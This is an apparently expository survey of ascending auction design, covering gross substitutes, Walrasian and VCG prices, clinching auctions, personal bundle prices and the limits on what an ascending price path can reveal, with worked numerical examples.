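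The lowest Walrasian price of A is 0.5, because Mona would want it at any lower price. When A costs 0.5, Liam prefers B unless it costs at least 2,000, so the lowest price of B is 2,000. In the approximate auction, Kate claims B and Liam claims A, both at a price of zero, and Mona won't pay 1 for either. The auction ends immediately at those prices, so an error of half a step in the price of A leads to an error of 2,000 in the price of B.

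A small enough step would fix this for any particular group of bidders, but Zhou and Serizawa show that no step chosen in advance is small enough for every group.

The VCG formula also has a problem without quasi-linear utility, because a bidder's value for an item is no longer a single number. The obvious substitute is the most she would pay for the item rather than go without. Zhou and Serizawa give an example where the formula, using these values, sets prices of 1 for flat A and 2 for flat B and assigns the flats to two bidders who would both rather have A at those prices. One of them would pay up to 30 for B and only 10 for A, yet she prefers A when both are cheap.

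Zhou and Serizawa cite earlier proofs that, when each bidder wants one item, a direct mechanism that charges the lowest Walrasian prices is efficient and makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, even without quasi-linear utility. The difficulty is in finding these prices by raising prices step by step.

### Bidders who want several items

*A flow-based ascending auction to compute buyer-optimal Walrasian prices* (Eickhoff, McCormick and colleagues, 2024) shows why the one-item auction can't be reused by treating a bidder who wants two items as two bidders who want one each. Suppose the only buyer wants two items, worth 5 and 1 to her. She has no competition, so she should get both for nothing. If she is treated as two buyers, they compete for the better item until its price reaches 4.

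Gul and Stacchetti therefore built an auction for bidders who want bundles, assuming that every valuation satisfies gross substitutes. This condition requires that when some prices rise, at least one of a bidder's new favourite bundles still contains all the items from her old favourite whose prices did not change.

They proved that, if extra items never reduce a bundle's value, this condition is equivalent to one that is easier to picture. The second condition is that a bidder whose bundle is not her favourite at the current prices can always improve it by adding one item, dropping one item, or swapping one item for another. The bidder who has no use for a single shoe violates this condition, since she may have to add both shoes at once to gain anything.

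The hard part of the auction is deciding which prices to raise. When bidders want bundles, counting how many ask for an item is not enough, because a bidder who asks for it may be equally happy without it. Gul and Stacchetti instead work out how many items from a given set each bidder needs. Write $D_i(p)$ for bidder $i$'s demand set at prices $p$. For any set of items $T$, her requirement is

$$K_i(T,p) = \min_{S \in D_i(p)} |S \cap T|,$$

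the smallest number of items from $T$ that she can have while still getting one of her favourite bundles. Add up the requirements of all bidders and subtract the number of items in $T$:

$$f(T,p) = \sum_i K_i(T,p) - |T|.$$

If $f(T,p)$ is positive for some $T$, the bidders together need more items from $T$ than $T$ contains, so the auctioneer cannot satisfy them all. Gul and Stacchetti prove that, under gross substitutes, the auctioneer can give every bidder one of her favourite bundles if $f(T,p)$ is not positive for any $T$. When bidders want one item each, a bidder's requirement is 1 if all her favourites are in $T$ and 0 otherwise, so the test becomes the one Demange and colleagues used.

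The auction starts with all prices at zero. In each round, bidders report their demand sets, and the auctioneer finds the smallest set $T$ that maximizes $f$, called the excess demand set. A smallest one always exists because the intersection of any two maximizing sets also maximizes $f$. The auctioneer raises only the prices of the items in the excess demand set, and the auction stops when that set is empty.

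Gul and Stacchetti illustrate the idea with two bidders, here called Nora and Omar. Nora values A at 8, B at 9 and the pair at 12. Omar values A at 6, B at 8 and the pair at 14. The table shows the prices at each point where the auctioneer changes which items' prices are rising.

| Prices of A and B | Nora's favourites | Omar's favourites | $f$ for A | $f$ for B | $f$ for the pair | Prices to raise |
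|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | pair | pair | 1 | 1 | 2 | A and B |
| 3 and 3 | B or pair | pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 3 and 4 | A, B or pair | pair | 0 | 0 | 1 | A and B |
| 6 and 7 | A or B | B or pair | −1 | 0 | 0 | none |

When A and B both cost 3, Nora would be content with B alone, so a second copy of A would not help, but a second copy of B would satisfy everyone. The auctioneer therefore raises only the price of B. When A costs 3 and B costs 4, Nora would take either item, and a second copy of either would satisfy everyone. Both prices then rise together until Omar no longer minds losing A. Nora gets A for 6 and Omar gets B for 7.

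These are the lowest Walrasian prices, as they always are under gross substitutes and straightforward bidding. Finding the excess demand set directly would mean checking every set of items. Eickhoff and colleagues credit later researchers, including Lawrence Ausubel, with a faster method. It uses the function

$$L(p) = \sum_i V_i(p) + \sum_j p_j,$$

where $V_i(p)$ is the most bidder $i$ can gain at prices $p$, and $p_j$ is the price of item $j$. If the auctioneer raises the prices of the items in $T$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, each bidder's best gain falls by $\varepsilon K_i(T,p)$ and the sum of the prices rises by $\varepsilon |T|$. So $L$ falls by $\varepsilon f(T,p)$, and raising the prices of the excess demand set makes it fall fastest. $L$ is at its minimum exactly at the Walrasian prices. Gross substitutes gives this function a structure that lets standard algorithms find the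 right set without checking them all. Eickhoff and colleagues need only one network-flow calculation per round when a bidder's values simply add up to some maximum number of items.

### When straightforward bidding is an equilibrium

An auction that reaches the lowest Walrasian prices can still give bidders a reason to bid untruthfully. Under VCG, Nora would pay 14 − 8 = 6, the same as in the auction, but Omar would pay 12 − 8 = 4 instead of 7. He can also get B for 4 in the auction by dropping A when the prices of A and B are 3 and 4.

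Straightforward bidding is an equilibrium if there is no such gap. Gul and Stacchetti's "no gap" condition requires that there be no gap for any valuations the bidders might have. Their proof turns any deviation in the auction into a false report in VCG, where misreporting never benefits a bidder.

Suppose the others bid straightforwardly while bidder $i$ does something else and wins bundle $S$ at final prices $\hat{p}$. Consider a replacement for bidder $i$ with additive values, who values each item in $S$ at its final price plus 1 and every other item at zero. At prices $\hat{p}$, the replacement bidder wants $S$ and the others still want what they got, so $\hat{p}$ are Walrasian prices for the market with the replacement. Every efficient allocation of that market gives the replacement bidder all of $S$.

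If bidder $i$ had reported these imaginary values in VCG, she would have won $S$ and paid some amount $q$. A VCG payment is never more than the cost of the bundle at Walrasian prices, so $q \le \hat{p}(S)$. Therefore

$$\text{gain from honesty in the auction} = \text{gain from honesty in VCG} \ge v_i(S) - q \ge v_i(S) - \hat{p}(S).$$

The equality holds because there is no gap, and the first inequality holds because truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in VCG. The last expression is what she gained by deviating, so she would have done at least as well by bidding straightforwardly. The equality fails for Omar, who gains 1 in the auction and 4 in VCG by being honest.

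The argument applies to each list of valuations separately, so it holds whatever a bidder believes about the others' values, but it requires the others to bid straightforwardly.

The no-gap condition holds when each bidder wants one item, and in the sufficiently replicated markets described earlier. It also holds if each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the items, because the sale then splits into separate single-item auctions. *Unit-Demand Bidders and Walrasian Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2014) lists this additive case among the simple ones where straightforward bidding in an ascending auction is an ex post equilibrium. Outside such cases the condition is hard to check, because it depends on the combination of bidders' valuations. For example, Omar's valuation would cause no trouble if he were bidding against someone whose values were additive.

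### Why the auctioneer cannot learn enough

To avoid Omar's extra cost, the auctioneer could run the same auction, watch how demand changes as prices rise, and charge the VCG payments at the end instead of the final prices. With only Nora and Omar this would work, since the auctioneer can tell from the prices at which they change their demands what each would add to the other's total. Gul and Stacchetti prove that this method can't always work with three or more bidders and four or more items, even if every valuation satisfies gross substitutes.

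Their example has three bidders, here called Pia, Raj and Tess, and four items. The bidders' values for single items are as follows, where $x$ and $y$ are numbers between 1 and 3.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Raj | 6 | 6 | $x$ | 0 |
| Tess | $y$ | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A and B are close substitutes for Pia, who values either one alone at 8 and both together at 9. The same is true of C and D. Raj and Tess each count only the better of A and C, and only the better of B and D. Each bidder's values add across pairs, so Pia values A and C together at 16, and Raj values A and B together at 12.

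In every efficient allocation, Pia gets one item from {A, B} and one from {C, D}, Raj gets the other item from {A, B}, and Tess gets the other item from {C, D}. The total value is 16 + 6 + 6 = 28, and the only Walrasian price for each item is 6.

In VCG, Tess pays $x$, because without her Raj could have C as well as B, which would add $x$ to his value, while Pia would still get a total of 16 from A and D. Similarly, Raj pays $y$, because without him Tess would have a use for A. Pia pays 12. The seller would collect 24 at the Walrasian prices but less than 18 in VCG.

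To charge Tess correctly, the auctioneer must find out $x$, which is what C is worth to Raj. Raj's answers depend on $x$ only if C is at some point as attractive to him as A. That requires

$$p_C \le x \quad \text{and} \quad x - p_C \ge 6 - p_A.$$

Since $x$ is less than 3, the price of C must be below 3 at that moment and the price of A must be above 3. If this never happens, Raj would give the same answers for a slightly smaller $x$. The auction would then follow the same path and charge Tess the same amount, but her VCG payment would be different.

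To charge Raj correctly, the auctioneer must find out $y$ from Tess's answers. This requires the opposite, a moment when the price of A is below 3 and the price of C is above 3. If prices never fall, the two moments cannot both occur, because once the price of either item rises above 3 it stays there. So for some values of $x$ and $y$ the auction ends with the wrong payments.

The example extends to any larger auction by adding bidders who want nothing or items nobody wants. An efficient auction must charge VCG payments if truthful bidding is a dominant strategy and losers neither pay nor receive anything. Therefore, no auction with a single rising price per item can have all three properties for every gross-substitutes valuation.

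This is a stronger obstacle than the one Lavi and Oren found with two items, where the winners had to pay the final prices. Here the auctioneer may compute the payments from the price path in any way, but the path still lacks the necessary information. The argument does not depend on bidders' incentives, since all three answer honestly.

The impossibility proof depends on the auctioneer following a single path of linear and anonymous prices that never fall, and learning only the bidders' demand sets along it. If she could lower the price of A after learning $x$, or start a second auction from zero, she could go on to learn $y$. If she could quote each bidder different prices, she could make A expensive for Raj and C expensive for Tess at the same time. Bundle prices would help too, because Raj compares AB with BC and Tess compares CD with AD, so the auctioneer could make AB and CD expensive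 while keeping BC and AD cheap.

It also depends on the items being different. If all units are identical and each additional unit is worth less to a bidder than the one before, the auctioneer raises only one price, and Ausubel has shown that the auctioneer can compute the VCG payments by tracking excess demand as that price rises. Gul and Stacchetti conclude that this case and the case of one item per bidder are the most general settings in which versions of the English auction can be both efficient and strategy-proof.

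### When the efficient allocation is out of reach too

With Pia, Raj and Tess, a rising price per item finds the efficient allocation but not the VCG payments. If some items are complements, it may not find the allocation either. *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions* (Blumrosen and Nisan) proves this with two items and two bidders. One bidder values the pair at 2, A alone at $\alpha$ and B alone at $\beta$, both between 0 and 1. The other values any bundle at 2, so the efficient allocation gives him one item and gives the first bidder whichever item she values more.

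As long as both prices are below 1, the first bidder asks for the pair, because adding the second item is worth more than 1 to her. To learn anything about $\alpha$ or $\beta$, the auctioneer must raise one of the prices above 1. If the price of A rises above 1, the bidder will never ask for A alone, since it is worth less than 1 to her, and the auctioneer can't learn $\alpha$. Likewise, if the price of B rises above 1, the auctioneer can't learn $\beta$. Quoting the bidders different prices doesn't help, because only the first bidder has anything to reveal.

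If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best the auctioneer can do is learn one of them and assign that item to the first bidder if it is worth at least 1/2. The expected loss in this example is less than 2% of the total value.

The losses can be much larger with more items. Blumrosen and Nisan construct valuations for which no ascending auction with item prices can guarantee more than a fraction

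$$\max\left\{\frac{4}{n}, \frac{4}{\sqrt{m}}\right\}$$

of the highest possible value, where $n$ is the number of bidders and $m$ the number of items. With 100 items and ten bidders, that is 40%. This is a worst case, and it doesn't tell a seller what to expect from ordinary bidders.

Running the auction several times with item prices does not solve the problem either. In another of their constructions, the efficient allocation depends on which bundle of half the items one bidder values highly. To learn about one such bundle, the auctioneer has to make all the other items expensive, so each run starting from zero prices can reveal the value of only one. There are 252 such bundles with ten items and more than 155 million with thirty.

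Prices for whole bundles also fail if they are the same for everyone. Suppose two bidders compete for four items, A, B, C and D. The first values AC and BD at 2 each and CD at $\alpha$. The second values AB and CD at 2 each and BD at $\beta$. Again $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are between 0 and 1, and each bidder values any other bundle as much as the best of their listed bundles that it contains. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the first bidder should get CD and the second AB. Otherwise the first should get AC and the second BD.

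The first bidder will ask for CD only once BD costs more than 1. At that price the second bidder, who values BD at less than 1, will not ask for it, so the auctioneer learns nothing about $\beta$. To learn $\beta$, she would have to raise the price of CD above 1, and then she could not learn $\alpha$. Blumrosen and Nisan prove that the bound above also applies to auctions with anonymous bundle prices.

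These results hold even if bidders answer exactly as instructed and the auctioneer has unlimited computing power. Blumrosen and Nisan show that adding one suitable bidder to almost any group with gross-substitutes valuations can prevent every ascending item-price auction from finding the efficient allocation. The only exception is a group whose combined value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items. They also cite evidence from American spectrum sales that real bidders violate the substitutes condition, because phone companies value neighbouring licences more together than separately.

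Some ascending auctions always find the efficient allocation, but the ones Blumrosen and Nisan cite set a separate price for each bidder on every bundle.

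## How can an iterative auction recover VCG payments by asking more?

To charge VCG payments, an auctioneer must know how much the other bidders would gain from having the items that each winner takes. One path of item prices doesn't always give her that information, even if every bidder answers honestly. Designers have found several ways to get it, and the simplest works when all the units are identical.

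### Identical units

Ausubel (2004), in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, keeps the single rising price per unit and changes only what the winners pay. As soon as the other bidders want fewer units than there are for sale, a bidder is certain to win the difference, and she buys those units at the current price. Ausubel calls this clinching. If there are $M$ units and the others ask for $x_{-i}(p)$ of them at price $p$, then bidder $i$ has clinched

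$$\max\{0,\; M - x_{-i}(p)\}$$

units by the time the price reaches $p$, and she pays for each one at the price where this number went up.

In the auction with Gina and Hugo, two units are for sale and Hugo wants only one. Gina therefore clinches her first unit at a price of 0. When Hugo drops out at 8, she clinches the second unit at that price. She pays 8 in total, as in VCG, instead of 16. Hugo clinches nothing, because Gina would keep asking for both units until the price reached 9.

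The rule also gives the VCG payments in Gul and Stacchetti's example with three units, where each of two bidders values a first unit at 10, a second at 8 and a third at 2. At a price of 2 both bidders cut their demand from three units to two, so each clinches one unit at 2. At 8 one bidder gives up a second unit, and the other clinches it. The bidder with one unit pays 2 and the other pays 10.

Clinching works because a rival who drops a unit at price $p$ values that unit at $p$. The bidder who clinches the unit pays its value to that rival, which her own bids do not affect.

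This reasoning requires that each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. *An Efficient Ascending Auction for Private Valuations* (Baranov, 2018) gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. A bidder values one unit at 20, two at 25 and three at 40. She asks for three units while the price per unit is below 10, and for one unit while it is between 10 and 20. She never asks for two, so the auctioneer can't find out that the second unit is worth only 5 to her, although another bidder's payment may depend on it.

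### A separate price list for each bidder

When the items differ, the auctioneer can quote each bidder her own price for every bundle, as in iBundle, an auction Parkes designed in 1999. *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction* (Parkes and Ungar, 2002) describes its rounds. Each bidder names the bundles she likes best at her prices, knowing she will get at most one. The auctioneer chooses the combination of bids that brings in the most revenue, then raises the prices of the bundles that unsuccessful bidders named, for those bidders only. The auction ends when every bidder who still wants something has a bundle she named.

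In Ausubel and Milgrom's (2002) ascending auction, bidders name their own prices, and each new offer a bidder makes for the same bundle must be higher than her last. In the proxy version, each bidder reports her valuation to a program, which bids straightforwardly on her behalf. Mishra and Parkes note in *Ascending Price Vickrey Auctions For General Valuations* (2004) that without the proxies this auction is equivalent to iBundle.

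De Vries and colleagues derive a third auction from linear programming, an approach that Lahaie and Lubin's 2025 paper also takes. They write the search for an efficient allocation as a linear program, a problem of maximizing a sum under linear constraints. Every such program has a partner problem, called its dual. Here the dual is to find prices that minimize

$$\sum_i \pi_i + R,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the most that bidder $i$ can gain at her prices, and $R$ is the highest revenue the seller could collect at those prices. This sum is never less than the total value of an efficient allocation, because each bidder's best gain is at least her gain from her efficient bundle, and $R$ is at least the revenue from selling those bundles. The two are equal exactly at CE prices.

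Values are whole numbers, and the auction starts at zero prices, where the sum is usually too large. In each round, bidders report their whole demand sets, and the auctioneer lists the allocations that bring in revenue $R$ while giving every bidder either a bundle from her demand set or nothing. A group of bidders is undersupplied if none of these allocations gives every member a bundle she demands, and minimally undersupplied if removing any one member would leave a group that is not undersupplied. The auctioneer picks a minimally undersupplied group and raises each member's price by 1 for every bundle she demands. If the group has $k$ members, each one's best gain falls by 1 and the seller's revenue rises by $k-1$, so the sum falls by 1.

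In the example of Nora and Omar, the auction with one price per item ended at 6 for A and 7 for B. Nora values A at 8, B at 9 and the pair at 12, and Omar values them at 6, 8 and 14. At first both want only the pair, so they form a minimally undersupplied group and remain one until the end.

| Round | Nora's prices for A, B and the pair | Omar's prices for A, B and the pair | Revenue from selling the pair | Revenue from A to Nora and B to Omar |
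|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 4 | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| After 8 | 4, 5, 8 | 0, 2, 8 | 8 | 6 |
| After 10 | 6, 7, 10 | 2, 4, 10 | 10 | 10 |

After ten rounds the auctioneer can satisfy both bidders without giving up revenue. Nora gets A for 6 and Omar gets B for 4, their VCG payments. The sum of gains and revenue has fallen from 26 to 16, which is the value of the efficient allocation.

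Each price in the table is the bidder's value for the bundle minus her best gain at that point, or zero if that difference is negative. No bundle leaves a bidder's demand set during the auction. Each increase raises the price of every bundle in her demand set by 1, so these bundles still give her equal gains, and because values are whole numbers, no other bundle can give her a larger gain.

### Which valuations this works for

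Even when prices differ by bidder and by bundle, CE prices never leave a bidder with more than she would gain in VCG. At such prices the total value is $V(N) = \sum_j \pi_j + R$. Without bidder $i$, the others can't reach more than the sum of their own best gains and $R$, so $V(N \setminus i) \le \sum_{j \ne i} \pi_j + R$. Subtracting gives

$$\pi_i \le V(N) - V(N \setminus i),$$

and the right-hand side is her VCG gain. An auction that charges final prices therefore has to bring every bidder's gain down to exactly this level and stop there.

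Sometimes no CE prices do this for all bidders at once. According to de Vries and colleagues, Bikhchandani and Ostroy proved in 2002 that such prices exist if and only if agents are substitutes, meaning that for every group of bidders $G$

$$V(N) - V(N \setminus G) \ge \sum_{j \in G} \big[ V(N) - V(N \setminus j) \big].$$

The value lost by removing a whole group of bidders must be at least the sum of the losses from removing each member alone. This condition fails when two bidders need each other to win. For example, if two small bidders can outbid a large one who wants everything together but not alone, removing either small bidder loses as much value as removing both.

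Even when agents are substitutes, the auction of de Vries and colleagues can miss the VCG payments. In the early rounds it may raise prices for a small group of bidders who compete mainly with one another. If the condition fails within that group, some prices can go too high, and an ascending auction can't bring them down again. To rule this out, de Vries and colleagues assume submodularity, which requires that a bidder never adds more value to a larger set of bidders than to a smaller set contained in it:

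$$V(G \cup j) - V(G) \ge V(G' \cup j) - V(G') \quad \text{whenever } G \subseteq G'.$$

Under this condition, their auction ends in the VCG payments no matter which minimally undersupplied group the auctioneer picks in each round. Ausubel and Milgrom's auction needs the same condition. The condition holds if every bidder's valuation satisfies gross substitutes, which is why personal bundle prices succeed with Nora and Omar.

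De Vries and colleagues also show that the auction can't be extended much beyond gross substitutes. In their example, three bidders compete for A and B, and $\alpha$ is −1, 0 or 1.

| | A | B | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Viktor | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Wendy | 8 + α | 2 + α | 8 + α |

Uma's valuation violates gross substitutes because the pair is worth more to her than the two items separately. The efficient allocation gives B to Viktor and A to Wendy. Without Wendy, the others could reach a total value of 16 by giving Uma the pair. With Wendy, they get only Viktor's value of 10, so she pays 16 − 10 = 6. Similarly, Viktor pays 16 − (8 + α) = 8 − α.

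To charge Viktor correctly, the auctioneer has to learn $\alpha$ from Wendy. But $\alpha$ raises her value for every bundle by the same amount, so it never affects which bundle she prefers. Her choices would reveal $\alpha$ only if she preferred to buy nothing, and that can't happen while A costs her less than $8 + \alpha$. Her price for A never falls during the auction and has to end at 6, so it never goes above 6, and the auctioneer can't learn $\alpha$.

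The general theorem covers sales of two items to at least three bidders. If one bidder's valuation violates gross substitutes, the others can have gross-substitutes valuations for which no ascending auction always ends in the VCG payments, even with a separate price for every bidder and bundle. The theorem assumes that winners pay the final prices they see.

A seller might then settle for a bidder-optimal competitive equilibrium, where no other equilibrium makes some bidders better off without making others worse off. Lamy proves in *Ascending auctions* that when bidders are not substitutes, no standard ascending auction reaches such an equilibrium under truthful bidding either. The result extends to settings where the VCG gains are themselves equilibrium gains, so the possible lack of suitable prices is not the only obstacle.

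### Several price paths

In *An Efficient Dynamic Auction for Heterogeneous Commodities*, Ausubel avoids both bundle prices and personal prices by running more than one auction. His method extends clinching to different kinds of items, such as the three-month and six-month bills that the US Treasury sells on the same day.

The extension needs one change to the payment rule, because when one item becomes more expensive, a rival may switch to another item and take back a unit that a bidder seemed certain to win. Ausubel therefore credits a bidder with one unit at the current price whenever the others' demand for an item falls by one, and debits her one unit at the current price whenever it rises by one. Ausubel (2000), an early version of the same paper, gives an example with ten units of A and eight of B, in which the final prices are 7 and 8. One bidder wins four units of A and two of B,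 which would cost 44 at those prices, but she pays 34, her credits minus her debits. This includes one debit of 7, because a rival moved from A to B when the price of A went from 5 to 6.

If the rivals bid straightforwardly, the bidder's payment depends only on the starting and final prices, not on the path between them. A rival who switches bundles is indifferent between the two at the current prices, so the bundles differ in cost by as much as they differ in value to him. The credits minus the debits therefore equal the value that the rivals have given up since the start.

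For this to be the VCG payment, the path must start at prices where the other bidders would take all the items and end at prices where the market clears with everybody. The starting point is different for each bidder. In the 2000 version, the auctioneer runs one auction without each bidder in turn, then a final auction with everybody, and works out each bidder's payment along a path from the prices that cleared the market without that bidder to the final prices. The published version runs the rising price paths in parallel.

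These extra auctions solve the problem in the example with Pia, Raj and Tess, where no single path of item prices could reveal both $x$, Raj's value for C, and $y$, Tess's value for A. The lowest market-clearing prices in the separate auctions are as follows.

| Auction | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Tess | 7 − x | 7 − x | 1 | 0 |
| Without Raj | 1 | 0 | 7 − y | 7 − y |
| With everybody | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

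Suppose Tess returns to the first of these auctions and the price of C starts to rise above 1. Raj switches from C to A, so the auctioneer credits Tess with C at a price of 1 and debits A from her at 7 − x. When the price of A reaches 6, Raj gives it up, and the auctioneer credits Tess with A at 6. She ends up with C and pays 1 − (7 − x) + 6 = x, which is her VCG payment. In the same way, Raj pays y.

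Ausubel proves that straightforward bidding is an equilibrium of this procedure. If the others bid straightforwardly, a bidder's gain equals the total value of the final allocation minus an amount she can't influence, just as in VCG. She therefore does best by letting the auction reach an efficient allocation.

A single path from a common starting point keeps this property, but the payments are those of VCG with reserve prices equal to the starting prices. They differ from the ordinary VCG payments by an amount that depends only on the other bidders. The difference can leave a bidder worse off than if she had not taken part, or reduce the seller's revenue.

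Ausubel's procedure requires gross substitutes when the items are indivisible, because otherwise clearing prices may not exist. When the items are perfectly divisible, it is enough that each bidder's value rises at a steadily falling rate as she gets more.

Following several price paths can also remove the restrictions on the auction of de Vries and colleagues. They prove that if the auctioneer leaves one bidder out of the group whose prices rise whenever possible, that bidder ends up with her VCG payment, whatever the valuations are. Running the auction once for each bidder, leaving out a different one each time, therefore gives all the VCG payments.

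Both methods require a lot of extra bidding. Mishra and Parkes also object that bidders have no reason to take part in a path used only to calculate another bidder's payment.

### One path and a discount at the end

Parkes and Ungar proposed a way to keep a single price path for any valuations. The auctioneer raises personal bundle prices until they are universal competitive equilibrium (UCE) prices, which means they are CE prices both for all the bidders together and when any one bidder is removed. The allocation may differ in each case. Prices equal to the bidders' full values are always UCE prices.

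The winners don't pay these prices. If bidder $i$ wins bundle $S_i$, she pays

$$p_i^{\text{VCG}} = p_i(S_i) - \big[ R(N) - R(N \setminus i) \big],$$

where $R(N)$ is the highest revenue the seller could get from all the bidders at the final prices, and $R(N \setminus i)$ is the highest revenue without bidder $i$. The discount is the amount that bidder $i$'s presence adds to the seller's revenue.

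The formula follows from the way total value splits into gains and revenue. Since the prices are CE prices both with and without bidder $i$,

$$V(N) = \sum_j \pi_j + R(N) \quad \text{and} \quad V(N \setminus i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \pi_j + R(N \setminus i).$$

Both equations use the same prices, so the best gains $\pi_j$ are the same in both. Subtracting the second from the first shows that bidder $i$'s VCG gain is $\pi_i + R(N) - R(N \setminus i)$. She already gains $\pi_i$ at the listed prices, so her discount must be $R(N) - R(N \setminus i)$. Mishra and Parkes also prove the converse, that an auctioneer who knows only CE prices and the allocation can work out every VCG payment only if the prices are UCE.

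Suppose Xavier wants item A, Yasmin wants item B, and Zoe would like both.

| | A | B | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier's values | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Yasmin's values | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Zoe's values | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Xavier's final prices | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Yasmin's final prices | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Zoe's final prices | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The efficient allocation gives A to Xavier and B to Yasmin. At the final prices the seller's highest revenue is 60. Without Xavier it is 40, from selling B to Yasmin or the pair to Zoe. Without Yasmin it is also 40, from selling A to Xavier and B to Zoe, or the pair to Zoe. Xavier therefore pays 20 − (60 − 40) = 0, and Yasmin pays 40 − (60 − 40) = 20.

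These are the VCG payments. Without Xavier, the others could reach a total value of 40, which Yasmin already gets, so Xavier pays 0. Without Yasmin, the others could reach 50, and Xavier gets 30, so Yasmin pays the difference of 20.

In this example, no CE prices could match the VCG payments without a discount. Zoe wins nothing, so her CE price for the pair must be at least 40. The seller could collect that much from her, and a CE allocation must maximize the seller's revenue, so Xavier and Yasmin would have to pay at least 40 between them. In VCG they pay 20. Agents are not substitutes here, because removing Xavier reduces the total value by 30 and removing Yasmin reduces it by 20, but removing both reduces it by only 30.

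Parkes and Ungar's auction, iBundle Extend & Adjust, runs like iBundle but continues until the prices are UCE. With steps of 10, it could proceed as follows, where Xavier's price for the pair always equals his price for A, and Yasmin's always equals her price for B.

| Round | Xavier's price for A | Yasmin's price for B | Zoe's prices for B and the pair | Highest revenue | Whose prices rise next |
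|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | Zoe |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0, 10 | 10 | Xavier and Yasmin |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0, 10 | 20 | Zoe |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0, 20 | 20 | Zoe |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10, 30 | 30 | Xavier and Yasmin |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 10, 30 | 40 | Zoe |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 20, 40 | 40 | Yasmin |
| 8 | 20 | 30 | 20, 40 | 50 | Yasmin |
| 9 | 20 | 40 | 20, 40 | 60 | nobody |

The original iBundle would stop at round 7, when Zoe is just as happy to buy nothing, and charge Xavier and Yasmin 20 each. But those prices are not UCE, because without Xavier the seller would sell the pair to Zoe for 40 and Yasmin would get nothing, although she would still gain 20 by buying B at her price. The auctioneer therefore keeps raising Yasmin's price until it reaches 40. Yasmin's payment is already settled at 20 by round 7, and her answers in the last two rounds affect only what Xavier pays.

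Mishra and Parkes show that the auctioneer has wide freedom in choosing whose prices to raise. She can start at zero and in each round pick any bidders who still want to buy something, raising the prices of all the bundles they demand by one step. If the bidders answer honestly and she stops at UCE prices, the discounts always give the VCG payments. But raising everyone's prices in every round could bring them close to the bidders' full values, so that she learns almost as much as in a sealed auction, while raising one bidder's prices at a time could make the auction very slow.

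If agents are substitutes, an auction that discounts winners' final prices needs no extra rounds, because the prices at which it first reaches a competitive equilibrium are already UCE prices. Auctions in which winners pay the final prices need a stronger condition, submodularity, to guarantee the VCG payments.

The auctioneer also cannot protect provisional winners from price increases. *On minimal ascending auctions with payment discounts* (Lamy, 2012) considers auctions that allow discounts but never raise a provisional winner's prices. No auction of this kind can produce the VCG payments for all valuations. In the example, the last two rounds raise Yasmin's prices even though she is set to win B.

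The method depends on complicated prices, even when the valuations are simple. For Nora and Omar, no prices that add up over items are UCE, even if each bidder faces different prices. Nora gets A when both bidders are present and the pair when Omar is absent, so she must be indifferent between A and the pair, which means B must cost her 12 − 8 = 4. Similarly, A must cost Omar 14 − 8 = 6. Nora gains 5 from B at her price, so she will accept A only if it costs her 3 or less. But the seller would then earn more by selling both items to Omar, whose price for A is 6.

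With many items there are a huge number of possible bundle prices, but the auctioneer only has to announce prices for bundles that bidders show interest in. Bidders also see prices they will not pay and have to respond to them as if they would. Mishra and Parkes suggest updating each bidder's discount every round so she can follow it.

### Asking for a value directly

Baranov thinks personal bundle prices are too awkward for most real sales. His auction has one rising price per item, the same for every bidder, and asks bidders directly for some of the values that their demand doesn't reveal. The bidder who values one unit at 20, two at 25 and three at 40 would cut her demand from three units to one when the price reached 10. The auctioneer would then ask how much more two units are worth to her than one, and she would answer 5.

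When the items differ, the rule relies on prices never falling. An honest bidder who has asked for some bundle has no reason to ask later for a larger bundle that contains it, so the auctioneer can't learn the larger bundle's value from her demand. Whenever she asks for a new bundle, the auctioneer therefore asks how much more each larger bundle containing it is worth to her, unless she has already revealed this.

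The auctioneer estimates each bidder's value for every bundle. For the bundles covered by a bidder's answers, the estimates all differ from her true values by the same amount, so the differences between them are exact. For all other bundles, the auctioneer assumes the highest value consistent with her answers. The auction can stop once the best estimated allocation uses only bundles covered by the answers, both with all the bidders present and with each one removed. The auctioneer then applies the VCG formula to the estimates.

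In Baranov's example, Anna values item A at 3 and item B at 0, Boris values B at 10 and A at 0, and Clara values the pair at 8 and either item alone at 1. The prices of A and B rise together from zero. When they reach 3, Anna drops out and tells the auctioneer that B is worth nothing to her. Only the price of B continues to rise. When it reaches 5, the pair costs 8, so Clara drops out and reports that each item alone is worth 1 to her.

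The auctioneer now knows that Anna should get A and Boris should get B, but not what Anna should pay. Without Anna, either Boris would get B and Clara would get A, or Clara would get the pair, which she values at 8. The first option is at least as good if B is worth 7 or more to Boris. The auctioneer therefore raises the price of B to 7 and stops there with Boris still in, without learning that he would have gone to 10. Anna then pays 1, the value of A to Clara, and Boris pays 8 − 3 = 5.

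Baranov proves that the auction produces the VCG outcome for any private valuations and that truthful answers are an equilibrium, as long as the rules keep each bidder's answers consistent with some valuation. The auction becomes Ausubel's clinching auction when the units are identical and each is worth less than the one before.

Answering the extra questions can be a lot of work. A bidder who goes straight from wanting all the items to wanting nothing has to report her value for every bundle at once, or 1,023 values in a sale of ten items. Baranov suggests letting bidders report only the bundles that interest them and treating the rest as adding no value. The auctioneer can also skip bundles that the bidder's earlier answers rule out of any efficient allocation.

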